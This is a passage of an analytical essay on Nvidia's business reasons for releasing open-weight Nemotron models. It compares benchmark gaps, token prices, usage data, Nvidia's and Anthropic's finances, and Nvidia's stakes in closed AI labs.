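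Nvidia may also publish models to show that its chips' features are useful. Since the Ampere generation of 2020, its chips have included circuits that save work when many of a model's weights are zero, but Catanzaro thinks people don't use them enough. Such a feature sells few chips until someone shows that it works. By releasing a good model along with the recipe for training it in NVFP4, a four-bit format, Nvidia gives other developers a reason to buy Blackwell chips. Nvidia's training software, Megatron, began with a similar purpose. Catanzaro recalls that in 2017 some companies claimed the new Transformer models couldn't be built on Nvidia's systems, and he wanted to show what those systems could do.

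### Other reasons to publish

The motive Lambert suggests, keeping developers on CUDA, has become more pressing because many of the best free models are Chinese. US export controls limit what Nvidia can sell in China, so Chinese developers have good reason to make their models work on domestic chips, above all Huawei's Ascend line. When China's DeepSeek released its V3.1 model in August 2025, it said it had chosen the model's number format to suit the next generation of Chinese chips, which is the same kind of co-design as Nvidia's NVFP4. Huawei had software ready for a later DeepSeek model, V3.2-Exp, on the day it came out that September.

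If developers in other countries came to rely on models tuned first for Ascend, they would have less reason to stay with CUDA. An American open model that runs best on Nvidia's hardware gives them an alternative. Ahmed (2026), in *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*, links the goal of a future for open-weight AI with that of keeping CUDA relevant. The danger is mostly potential for now, because people outside China mostly run Chinese models on Nvidia's chips, so these models probably still help Nvidia's sales.

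Nvidia may also want to avoid depending on a few powerful customers who could design their own chips. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026), written just after Huang resigned, gives this as Nvidia's financial interest in open models. Nvidia warns in its annual filing that some customers have the expertise to replace its products with their own. Free models help hospitals, start-ups and smaller clouds become buyers of computing in their own right. This motive differs from wanting cheap models, because Nvidia would be safer with a thousand medium-sized customers than with five huge ones even if the price of a token stayed the same.

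Some buyers also need models they can inspect. Briski told Stack Overflow that customers had refused to use certain models because they didn't know what the models had been trained on. Companies worry about legal liability for the data, and they can't audit a model they can use only through another company's service. Interest in Nemotron rose once Nvidia released its datasets. ServiceNow, which makes software for running large organizations, used the data to build its own model, Apriel.

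Governments have similar concerns. In his letter, Huang mentions national models in Japan, France, Sweden, India and Israel, and argues, as Catanzaro does, that openness makes AI safer. Nvidia's revenue from "sovereign AI", meaning computing that countries build for their own use, more than tripled in fiscal 2026 to over $30 billion, or about 14% of the total. A ministry that insists on keeping its data inside the country may never have been likely to buy from a closed lab, so free models can create demand for chips without taking business from such labs.

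The political benefits are harder to weigh. Nvidia presented its latest open models as a way to advance "U.S. technology leadership", a useful message for a company whose sales depend on export rules. But the phrase comes from a press release, where one would expect it whatever Nvidia's motive.

Huang himself may be part of the explanation. Lambert calls open models one of his "founder-style bets" and expects much of the funding to stop without him. *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a Financial Times report, also suggests that his exit could help the closed labs. The board has ruled out bringing him back as chief executive, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). One man's departure could matter this much because the benefits of open models to Nvidia are slow to arrive and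 hard to measure, so it may have taken a founder's authority to spend heavily on them.

### What each explanation predicts

These motives can all be true at once, but each would lead Nvidia to behave somewhat differently. The table lists the behavior that each motive alone seems to predict, and the last row shows what Nvidia has done.

| Explanation | Release training data? | Let models run on rival chips? | Match the best models? | Undercut customers who sell models? |
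|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make models cheap | Yes, to help more developers compete | Acceptable while Nvidia has most of the market | Close enough to limit closed models' prices | Yes, deliberately |
| Learn to design chips | No need | No need | Use the same methods, but needn't win | No, a side effect to avoid |
| Keep developers on CUDA | Yes, with recipes written for Nvidia's software | As little as possible | Match the best Chinese open models | No need |
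| Depend less on a few big customers | Yes, to help smaller developers | Not on those customers' own chips | Good enough to be a real alternative | Yes, the largest ones |
| Supply buyers who must inspect models | Yes, essential | Yes, if the buyers ask for it | Good enough for specialized work | Only a little |
| **What Nvidia does** | Releases much of it, including pretraining data since 2025 | License allows it, but Nvidia tunes for its own chips first | Behind the best so far, now promises "frontier accuracy" | Gives weights away, but runs no rival to ChatGPT |

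The data releases are difficult to explain as chip research. Lambert pointed out in the Interconnects interview that publishing pretraining data carries legal risk for any company, and Catanzaro agreed that it took courage. Nvidia had no reason to take that risk if it only wanted to learn what its next chip should do. Demand from buyers who want to inspect models explains the releases much better, and they are also consistent with Nvidia wanting more companies to build models.

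The releases fit less well with a wish to weaken the closed labs. When the Stack Overflow interviewer asked Briski whether big model providers had complained about Nemotron, she replied that relations were mostly very good and that their best feedback was about the datasets, which she called "a gift for everyone". Such data takes a lot of computing to produce, so releasing it lowers the labs' costs too. But a start-up that could never have afforded to make the data presumably gains more from it than OpenAI does, so the releases may still narrow the gap between them.

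Nemotron is more portable than the CUDA explanation alone would suggest. Its license does not tie it to Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia published the smallest Nemotron 3 model in ordinary 16-bit form as well as a compressed version, so people can run it on many kinds of chip. The NVFP4 format still gives Nvidia's hardware some advantage, because Nvidia's newest chips can use it directly, while someone with another company's chip may have to convert the weights first and may lose some speed or accuracy.

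Nvidia would have reason to build better models under most of these explanations, although its growing ambition seems to fit the price and customer-power explanations best. A free model limits the prices of closed ones only if it keeps up with them. But chip designers also need to know how the largest and newest models behave, and they would learn little from a Nemotron that was several years behind.

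Nvidia has also avoided competing openly with its customers. Catanzaro says the company is not trying to build a service like ChatGPT, and it invests in some of the closed labs. If Nvidia mainly wanted to take those labs' customers, it could run a cheap chatbot on its own machines, though it wouldn't need to, because cloud companies can offer Nemotron at low prices.

When Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super, Alibaba was already giving away a slightly better model of about the same size. If Nvidia only wanted cheap models, it could have let Alibaba pay for them. It spent the money anyway, which suggests that it wanted something Chinese models couldn't supply, such as knowledge for its own chip designers, an open model tuned for CUDA, or data that cautious Western buyers could check.

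The timing suggests that Nvidia has reasons beyond chip research for releasing models. Catanzaro said that Nvidia put more effort into open models during 2025 because closed models were doing well and the open ones "could use some more energy". Lambert remarked in the same conversation that Mark Zuckerberg had changed his mind about open models after Meta's earlier Llama releases, some of which Nvidia had built its own models on. Nvidia's chip designers would need Nemotron just as much whether or not Meta was releasing models, but a company that wants a good supply of open models has more reason to make them when others stop. The timing is not conclusive, because Nvidia had also just persuaded several separate research teams to work together, and Catanzaro largely credits that for the better models.

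### More use of AI, or lower profits for model sellers?

Nvidia's stated aim is to increase the use of AI. Outsiders infer that it also wants model sellers to earn less, so that more of the money goes to hardware. Direct evidence of this motive would be hard to find even if it were real, because Nvidia's executives would avoid telling OpenAI that they want its profits to fall. Nvidia's silence is therefore weak evidence either way.

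Both aims also lead to releasing the model. In the worked example, most of the chip seller's gain was profit that the model seller lost. A manager who cared only about selling more computing would still have released the model, and would have collected that profit without planning to.

These explanations differ when computing is scarce. Nvidia already expects more than $1 trillion in revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin chips from 2025 through 2027, and Lambert thinks AI models will remain far from a true commodity while computing is so short. During a shortage, free models would help Nvidia mainly by supporting high chip prices, which is close to what the outsiders suspect. Or they could help later, when supply has caught up and Nvidia needs new buyers. Catanzaro seems to be thinking of the longer term, since he compares open models to CUDA, which Nvidia supported for more than a decade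 before most people understood why it mattered.

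## Have models become cheap, and has the money moved to hardware?

Free models can hold down the price of closed models only if they are good enough to replace them. Nvidia also gains little if people download the models without running them, or if closed labs keep most of what users pay. There is now a good deal of evidence on all three points, though most of it is about Chinese models rather than Nvidia's.

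### How far behind are the free models?

The research group Epoch AI measures how many months open-weight models lag behind the leading model. It combines results from many standard tests, called benchmarks, into one score per model. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. The best closed model was 8 points ahead on average, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

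The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. Epoch also thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs sometimes hold back their best models. For cybersecurity skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months. A British government institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

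When the best models improve quickly, a short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60, and that 9-point gap matters more than the lag to a buyer who wants the best model on the market.

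The measured gap also depends heavily on the choice of tests. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models at 54 and GPT-5.5 at 60. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder index, with 60% of the score based on tests whose questions or answers are private. The gap between the best closed and open models was 3 points on the old version and 12 on the new one. Part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, since models score similarly on tests that most of them pass. Part probably comes from developers tuning open models to public tests, as Epoch suspects.

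Nemotron looks much worse on the new index. In June, Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia to test Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia's largest model, before its release. The model scored 47.7 on the old index, the highest of any American open model and about 6 points below China's Kimi K2.6. It now scores 12, half the median for large open models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B*. It correctly answers 86.7% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, an older set of hard science questions, but completes none of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, where a model has to do research on a computer. Nemotron seems good at answering questions but poor at long, independent work.

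The table lists scores and prices from November 2026. Each price is an average per million tokens, weighted 70% to cached input (text the model has already processed, which sellers discount), 20% to new input and 10% to output. For Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists $8 for new input, $40 for output and a 98% discount on cached input, for a weighted average of about $5.70.

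| Model | Developer | Weights | Score | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 65 | About $5.70 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | Open | 46 | $1.54 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | Open | 33 | $0.18 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Open | 32 | $0.90 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | Open | 31 | $0.18 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | Open | 30 | $0.18 |
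| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI, China | Open | 30 | $0.19 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Open | 26 | $0.40 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection, US | Open | 18 | $0.23 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia, US | Open | 14 | $0.13 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | Open | 12 | $0.42 |

Moonshot had not published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by late October. It probably has since, because Artificial Analysis now lists the model among those with downloadable weights, and 18 services offer it. If the model is not counted as open, the best open model is 32 points behind Fable 5.2 instead of 19.

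### The price of a token and the price of a task

Mid-level models are close to being a commodity. Four open models from four developers score between 30 and 33 and cost 18 or 19 cents. Xiaomi's activates 42 billion parameters for each token and DeepSeek's 16 billion, so by the usual rule of thumb Xiaomi's needs about 2.6 times as much computing, yet the two cost the same. Sellers with such different costs are probably matching a market price. GLM-5.3 costs five times as much for a similar score. Its buyers may be paying for strengths that a general index only partly reflects, since Epoch ranks it as the best open model in cybersecurity.

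Open weights have not made the most capable models nearly as cheap. Artificial Analysis reported in July 2026 that Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6 but $15 for its successor, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per benchmark task at the time, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the price increase must cover higher costs, because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.6. Other companies can host the model and undercut Moonshot, but they need a lot of expensive hardware.

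Prices per token can also mislead. An AI agent that writes software works in many small steps and rereads most of its material at each one. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Fable 5.2 read about 28 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, a ratio of roughly 100 to 1. The price of cached input therefore matters much more for this kind of work than the averages in the table suggest. Fable 5.2 costs about 16 cents per million cached tokens, and the listed prices for Nemotron 3 Ultra imply about 11 cents, so the closed model costs only about 5 cents more per million tokens on the largest item.

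Nemotron 3 Ultra costs $2.50 per task at hosting companies' prices. GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI, cost $1.27 per task in October and scored 55. For long tasks, users of Nvidia's biggest free model can therefore pay about twice as much for a far weaker result. A company with its own idle machines could run Nemotron for less, and Nemotron would compare better on short questions, where there is little to reread.

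Anthropic's prices do not suggest that free models are putting much pressure on it. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8. Its successor, Fable 5.1, kept those prices, but Artificial Analysis found in September that it cost 20% more per task, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75%. In November Anthropic lowered the two main prices to $8 and $40 with Fable 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). But the new model does more work on each task, and the cost per task at its highest setting rose to $26.54, from $13.04 for Fable 5.1 on a slightly earlier version of the index.

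Competition from OpenAI may also explain the November price cut better than competition from any open model. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored within 4 points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task, and no open model came close to that combination of score and cost. In the worked example, a free model caps the price of a closed one when the two are close enough in quality, but for the most demanding work, the closest substitute for a closed model is currently another closed model.

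### Who uses open models?

Much of the public evidence on use comes from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to AI models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens sent through it, mostly using data about each request, such as which model answered and how long the text was, rather than the text itself. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. Chinese open models averaged about 13% of tokens over the year and reached nearly 30% in some weeks. Role-play and other creative conversation made up more than half of open-model use, followed by programming.

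*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) also used OpenRouter's data, so it is not fully independent evidence. Nagle and Yue found that closed models processed about 80% of tokens, at an average of six times the price of open ones. If those figures hold, closed models collected about 96% of the money (80 × 6 = 480, against 20 × 1 = 20 for open models). They then looked for cases where users paid for a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. Switching in all these cases would have cut average prices by over 70%. Extrapolating to the whole market, they estimated that users would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025.

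That estimate depends on benchmarks capturing what users want. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models are more robust and have useful qualities that benchmarks miss, especially for someone who brings a new kind of problem every day. The private tests in the newer index support this, and some of the missing $24.8 billion was probably never available. But habit and the cost of switching can also keep users on a worse product, and Nagle and Yue's data can't show which reason matters more.

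OpenRouter's customers are also probably readier than most to try open models, since most are developers who chose a service that makes changing models easy. Its records leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, companies that buy from the labs under contract, and anyone who runs a model on their own hardware. That last group uses open models almost by definition. Closed models very likely have an even larger share of spending than OpenRouter's records suggest, but nobody can say with confidence what share of all tokens they have. OpenRouter has also grown so fast since 2025 that proportions from that year may no longer hold.

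Nemotron's own share is even harder to measure. Kress's claim about OpenRouter only ranks it among American open models, a group that excludes most of the leading open models, and gives no market share. Download counts don't measure use either, because one download can serve millions of people or sit unused, and automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly. If a hospital runs Nemotron privately on Nvidia hardware, Nvidia has made the sale it wants, but the tokens won't appear in any public count.

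### DeepSeek R1 and the demand for chips

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem at length before it answers. According to Epoch AI, R1 rivaled OpenAI's o1 at about one-thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek had also reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, though this left out earlier research and experiments. Investors had to decide quickly whether cheap models were good or bad for Nvidia. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company.

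The sellers reasoned that if good models needed so little computing, AI companies would buy fewer chips. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, replied by citing the Jevons paradox. The English economist William Stanley Jevons had observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became worth using for many more purposes.

The paradox applies, and the chipmaker gains, only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. Suppose a new model needs a tenth of the computing per token, and its price also falls to a tenth. If elasticity is a constant e, use rises by a factor of 10^e, and total computing changes by a factor of 10^(e − 1). With an elasticity of 0.5, use roughly triples but chip demand falls to about a third. With an elasticity of 1.3, use rises about 20-fold and chip demand doubles.

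This condition is harder to meet than the one in the complement strategy. If a free model only removes the model seller's markup, each token needs as much computing as before, so any extra use means more computing. R1 combined a low price with an efficient design, and so does Nemotron. Nvidia's researchers are working to reduce the number of operations per token, even though Nvidia sells the machines that perform them. That makes sense for Nvidia if demand is elastic enough, or if efficient models keep customers from choosing competitors' chips.

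Investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 turned out to be wrong about its sales. Nvidia reported revenue of $35.1 billion in the quarter to October 2024 and $57.0 billion a year later, and its quarterly revenue has since doubled to $115.8 billion. But these figures don't show that cheap models caused the growth. Over the same period, closed labs were raising enormous sums and spending much of them on computing, Nvidia was introducing a new generation of chips, and models that reason at length were using far more tokens per answer. For much of this time, Nvidia was also selling about as many of its best chips as it could have made, so its sales would have been similar whether R1 raised demand a little or lowered it a little.

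It isn't clear how much people used R1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with it, whereas they consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the programming work that made Anthropic rich. "Nobody" must be an exaggeration, since DeepSeek was the most used open-model developer in the OpenRouter study. But much of the use of open models was role-play, and R1 may have affected chip demand less through its own use than through other developers, who built on the training method DeepSeek published.

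The OpenRouter study also roughly estimates the elasticity of demand, and finds it very low. A model priced 10% lower had only about 0.5 to 0.7% more use, which implies an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. This is better evidence that users choose models by quality than that total demand wouldn't grow, so it doesn't show that efficient models would drastically cut the demand for chips. The study compares different models at one time, and expensive models tend to be better, so their quality hides much of the effect of their price. The comparison also leaves out people who start using AI only when it becomes cheap enough.

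Nvidia's sales to smaller clouds and other enterprises nearly tripled in the year to October 2026, while figures from secwatch.observer imply that its sales to the giant cloud and internet companies grew by only about 71%. We would expect this pattern if free models were turning more organizations into buyers of computing, but also if closed labs were renting from smaller clouds because the giants had run short of capacity. Some closed labs do rent from smaller clouds. To tell which explanation is right, we would need Nvidia to report which models its customers' machines run, and many customers wouldn't tell it.

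### Who earns the profit?

The hardware business is far more profitable than the model business. The table compares Nvidia's reported results for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, with Anthropic's third-quarter figures from Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

| | Nvidia | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion | $17 billion |
| Revenue a year earlier | $57.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
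| Operating profit or loss | $77.5 billion profit | $0.57 billion loss |
| Operating result per dollar of revenue | 67 cents | −3 cents |

Operating results are a fairer comparison than net income. Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes. Nvidia's net income for the six months to July included $23.7 billion in gains on shares in other companies, according to its quarterly filing (Nvidia, 2026). It spent $42.4 billion on shares in the same period. Nvidia invests in some closed labs, so part of what those labs pay for computing is money that Nvidia supplied.

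OpenAI's position was worse in the last detailed figures available to outsiders. The Information reported revenue of about $4.3 billion and an operating loss of about $7.8 billion for the first half of 2025. Those figures are too old to compare with this autumn's, but OpenAI's revenue did not cover its costs then either.

All this fits the claim that profit ends up with the hardware company, but free models don't seem to be the cause, because Nvidia's gross margin was already about this high when open models were weaker and less popular. It was 74.6% in the quarter to October 2024, before R1, 73.4% a year later and 74.8% in the latest quarter, and the company expects 71 to 72% in the next. Free models may still have helped, since a rise in Nvidia's own costs could have hidden the effect, but the steady margin is no evidence that profit has moved from model developers to Nvidia.

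Revenue has moved toward models. Anthropic's sales rose from about 2.5% of Nvidia's in the autumn of 2025 to about 15% a year later. Some of that growth may have come at OpenAI's expense, so it doesn't measure revenue across all model companies. Still, Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in a year while it charged more than almost anyone else, which a company selling a commodity against free competition would not normally achieve.

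Anthropic's operating loss is not a sign of commodity prices either. The company had made an operating profit the quarter before, and it mainly blamed the loss on expensive short-term contracts for computing. It also pays to train its next model out of what it earns from the current one. The best test would be Anthropic's margin on each token, counting only the cost of the computing that produced it. If free models were turning Claude into a commodity, that margin would be shrinking toward zero.

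The contracts suggest that so much money reaches hardware because computing is scarce and users are willing to pay the labs' high prices, rather than because models have become cheap. The scarcity lets owners of computing charge labs a great deal. This resembles the version of the worked example in which the chip seller can't expand its output, except that the model is still expensive. Nvidia doesn't get all the money, since cloud companies take a share and Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon.

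### How much of this is Nvidia's doing?

To the extent that models have become cheap, Chinese developers are mostly responsible. Among models with free weights, the best one at a given price per token limits what anyone else can charge. If Nvidia withdrew Nemotron, closed labs' prices would hardly change, because their customers could still threaten to switch to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scores 33 to Nemotron's 14 and costs five cents more per million tokens.

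Nemotron 3.5 Super VL does have a clear advantage in speed. It produces about 300 tokens per second and finishes a benchmark task in 4.5 minutes, compared with 177 tokens per second and 13 minutes for DeepSeek's model. Some of the time saved may come from tasks that it ends early without solving. But a company that needs to sort a million customer messages wants a fast, cheap model more than a highly capable one, and Nvidia probably does add to the competition for that kind of work.

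It also matters more to buyers who won't use a Chinese model, for legal or political reasons. In June, Nemotron 3 Ultra was their strongest American option. By November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had more than twice Nemotron's score at less than half the price, and Reflection's Beam 1.0 was also ahead of Nemotron. Nvidia has invested in both companies, so it has some part in their success, but as one of several investors.

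Nvidia may contribute more to open models indirectly than through its own Nemotron models. Other developers train on the datasets it publishes and use its free software, and many open models, including Chinese ones, were first trained on its chips. Nobody has measured how much weaker or more expensive these models would be without that help. An estimate of the effect of Nvidia's open releases should count only the data, the training recipes and some of the software, because Nvidia would have sold the chips whether or not it published models.

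So far, Nvidia has received much of the benefit of cheap models without having to supply the best ones. That benefit comes mainly from outside China, since Nvidia's forecast for its next quarter assumes no sales of data-center computing to Chinese customers. The benefit also depends on companies that Nvidia doesn't control. Lambert expected Chinese open-model labs to be the first to run short of money, possibly before the end of 2026, and expected the effect to show in their models three to nine months later. If those labs stopped publishing their best weights, Nvidia would need a much better Nemotron to keep mid-range models as cheap as they are now.

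## How far, and for how long, would Nvidia go?

If Chinese labs stopped publishing their best models, Nvidia could probably afford to build a much better Nemotron. But a free model good enough to ruin OpenAI and Anthropic would hurt Nvidia too, because closed labs are among its largest sources of demand and it owns shares in both. The simplest version of the complement strategy, in which the chipmaker wants models to cost nothing, doesn't account for this.

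### The labs as customers

Nobody outside Nvidia knows how much of its revenue comes from closed labs, which mostly rent their computing from cloud companies. Nvidia divides its data-center revenue only into hyperscale companies and everyone else. The table combines Nvidia's filing for the quarter ended July 26, 2026, with later figures from secwatch.observer. The October 2025 row is calculated from the growth rates.

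| Quarter ending | Hyperscale companies | AI clouds, industry and enterprise | Second group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $24.2 billion | $16.9 billion | 41% |
| October 2025 | About $35 billion | About $16 billion | 31% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 43% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

The second group matters here because most of its members can't design their own chips the way Amazon and Google do. It grew rapidly in the year to October 2026, but partly because the starting quarter was weak, and its share has risen by only three percentage points since July 2025.

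Both columns include revenue that comes indirectly from closed labs, but neither shows it separately. OpenAI, for example, rents computing power from both Microsoft and CoreWeave. In the July filing, Nvidia estimates that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a "meaningful" amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia doesn't name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in those words.

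Nvidia would like to depend less on any single lab. When Nvidia (2026) announced its July results, Huang said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout" and that many labs now were. He was speaking to investors, who worry about such dependence, so he had reason to stress the change.

### Shares and guarantees

At the end of July Nvidia held $99 billion of shares in other companies and had promised to invest another $25 billion. Its holdings in private companies had grown from $3.8 billion to $47.9 billion in a year. It has kept buying since. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's purchases to late October were nearly twelve times those of the same period in 2025. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" because a fall in AI spending would reduce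 both its chip sales and the value of its shares in AI companies.

Critics call these investments circular. Suppose Nvidia pays a lab $1 billion for new shares and the lab spends it all on Nvidia hardware. At a gross margin of 75%, that hardware costs Nvidia about $250 million to produce, so Nvidia has in effect bought $1 billion of shares for about $250 million. This is a good deal if Nvidia has chips to spare and the shares keep their value. It is less attractive during a shortage, because another customer would have paid cash for the same chips.

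The shares alone would not do much to restrain Nvidia. If they all lost half their value, Nvidia would lose about $50 billion, less than two-thirds of its operating profit in its latest quarter. And many of the shares are in companies that don't sell models. Losing the labs' orders would be worse, because that loss would recur every quarter.

Nvidia's guarantees tie it more closely to OpenAI. In August 2026 it agreed to cover part of the lease and power payments on data centers in Pike County, Ohio, if OpenAI defaults. The guarantees are capped at $105 billion and cover about 4.25 gigawatts of computing. They take effect in nine phases as the buildings open, starting in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, and shrink over each 20-year lease. They end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's hardware, with limited exceptions. So Nvidia has a direct interest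 in OpenAI earning enough to pay its rent for many years. OpenAI also seems to have had enough bargaining power to get Nvidia to guarantee its payments, and a strong open model would reduce that kind of power.

Other commitments give Nvidia more reason to want good free models. It has promised several smaller cloud companies to rent computing they can't sell to anyone else. These promises came to $36 billion in July, and Osmonbekov reports a $32 billion figure from Kress's November call with analysts. Nvidia owes less whenever other customers use the machines, and in some cases it receives a share of what they pay. A free model that brings hospitals and start-ups to these clouds therefore saves Nvidia money.

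### How good should the free model be?

Adding the hardware that labs buy for training to the worked example can show how these interests balance. Suppose the lab spends k on training hardware for each 1 of profit from selling its model. If k is above 1, outside investors supply the rest because they expect larger profits later. All of this spending goes to the chip seller, which keeps 75% of it as profit. Prices and everything else stay the same. The table shows the chip seller's total profit.

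| Training spending per 1 of lab profit (k) | Free model worth 30 less, or none | Worth 20 less | Worth 10 less | Just as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 1,225 | 1,600 | 2,025 |
| 1 | 1,575 | 1,750 | 1,900 | 2,025 |
| 2 | 2,250 | 2,275 | 2,200 | 2,025 |
| 3 | 2,925 | 2,800 | 2,500 | 2,025 |

When labs spend little on training relative to their profit, the chip seller does best with a free model that matches theirs. When they spend three times their profit, it does best with no useful free model. In between, it does best with a free model that holds down labs' prices but is clearly worse than their models. If g is the quality gap and k is labs' training spending as a multiple of their profit, the chip seller's total is ((90 − g)/2)² + 0.75k × g(90 − g)/2. This is highest at a gap of zero when k is below about 1.3, at a gap of 22.5 when k is 2, and at a gap of 30, where the free model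 is no longer useful, when k is above about 2.7.

Owning part of the lab changes the result less. A chip seller that owns a tenth of the lab has a claim to only 90 of the lab's 900 profit, while free models bring it an extra 1,125 if there is no training spending to lose.

Real labs spend more than they earn, as the losses at OpenAI and Anthropic show, so k could easily be above 1. But labs don't publish how much of their spending goes to training, and only the part that reaches Nvidia counts. If a lab spends 3 on training but half of that goes to Google's chips, k is only 1.5 and the best gap falls to 9. Nvidia should therefore be most willing to undercut labs that train on other companies' chips, above all Google, and least willing to undercut a lab that buys only from Nvidia. But a free model competes with all of them at once, so Nvidia can't choose which labs it undercuts.

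The differences in the row for k = 2 are also small. The best choice beats the worst by about 12%, so considerations outside the example, such as Nvidia's wish to limit the labs' bargaining power, could easily determine which one Nvidia makes.

On balance, these incentives favor a free model that does most ordinary business work well, while the closed labs keep the hardest and most profitable work.

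### What Nemotron 4 is for

In August, Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan that fits this prediction. People working on the project said the goal was to challenge the best open models, and didn't mention beating the best closed ones. With a trillion parameters, Nemotron 4 would be nearly twice the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra but much smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion.

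Nvidia's December preview, with its promise of "frontier accuracy", fits less well. It presents Nemotron 4 as a family for AI agents that work for hours on programming and office tasks, the kind of work that earns Anthropic and OpenAI much of their money. According to *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4, Its Next Open AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), the family's new architecture keeps agents fast as they accumulate material and lets each GPU serve more users.

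But Nvidia hasn't said which models it counts as the frontier, or as of what date. Its newest released model scores far below the best closed ones, and a model that matched today's leaders in early 2027 would probably trail newer ones by then. The improvement Nvidia quantifies is speed, which makes a mid-level model much cheaper to run but doesn't help it compete with the labs on the hardest tasks.

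The rest of the range also suggests that Nvidia expects customers to use several models together. IT之家 reports that Lightning is for cheap routine tasks and Ultra for the most complex ones. The small Nemotron 3.5 Decision model can pass a difficult request to a larger model, and Claude could fill that role as well as Ultra could. Customers who work this way would spend less on closed models but wouldn't stop paying for them.

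If Nemotron 4 stays behind the leaders, that could mean Nvidia is holding back or that it can't match labs that spend far more on training. Showing restraint would require more specific evidence, such as a stronger model that Nvidia uses internally but doesn't publish, and no such evidence has come to light. If Super or Ultra matches the best closed models on private tests of long tasks, Nvidia cares less about the labs' margins than the worked example suggests.

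### Meta's change of mind

Even if the strategy suits Nvidia now, it may not last. Meta once gave the same kind of reason for publishing its Llama models. In an open letter in July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving Llama away did not reduce its revenue, whereas OpenAI would have lost revenue by giving away its models. Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on another company's closed model the way Meta's apps depended on Apple's phones, and he expected outside developers to make Llama better and cheaper to run.

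A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, and kept the weights private, though it said it hoped to publish those of later versions. The stronger Muse Wonder came out in October and the low-cost Muse Ember by early November. Developers pay to use both, and Artificial Analysis compares their cost per task. So within about two years of the letter, Meta was competing in the business he had said it was not in.

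Meta still had its advertising business, but it had decided to spend much more on AI and to compete for the best model, and a company that invests that much has more reason to charge for the result. Safety may also have played a part, since Zuckerberg later mentioned new risks. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

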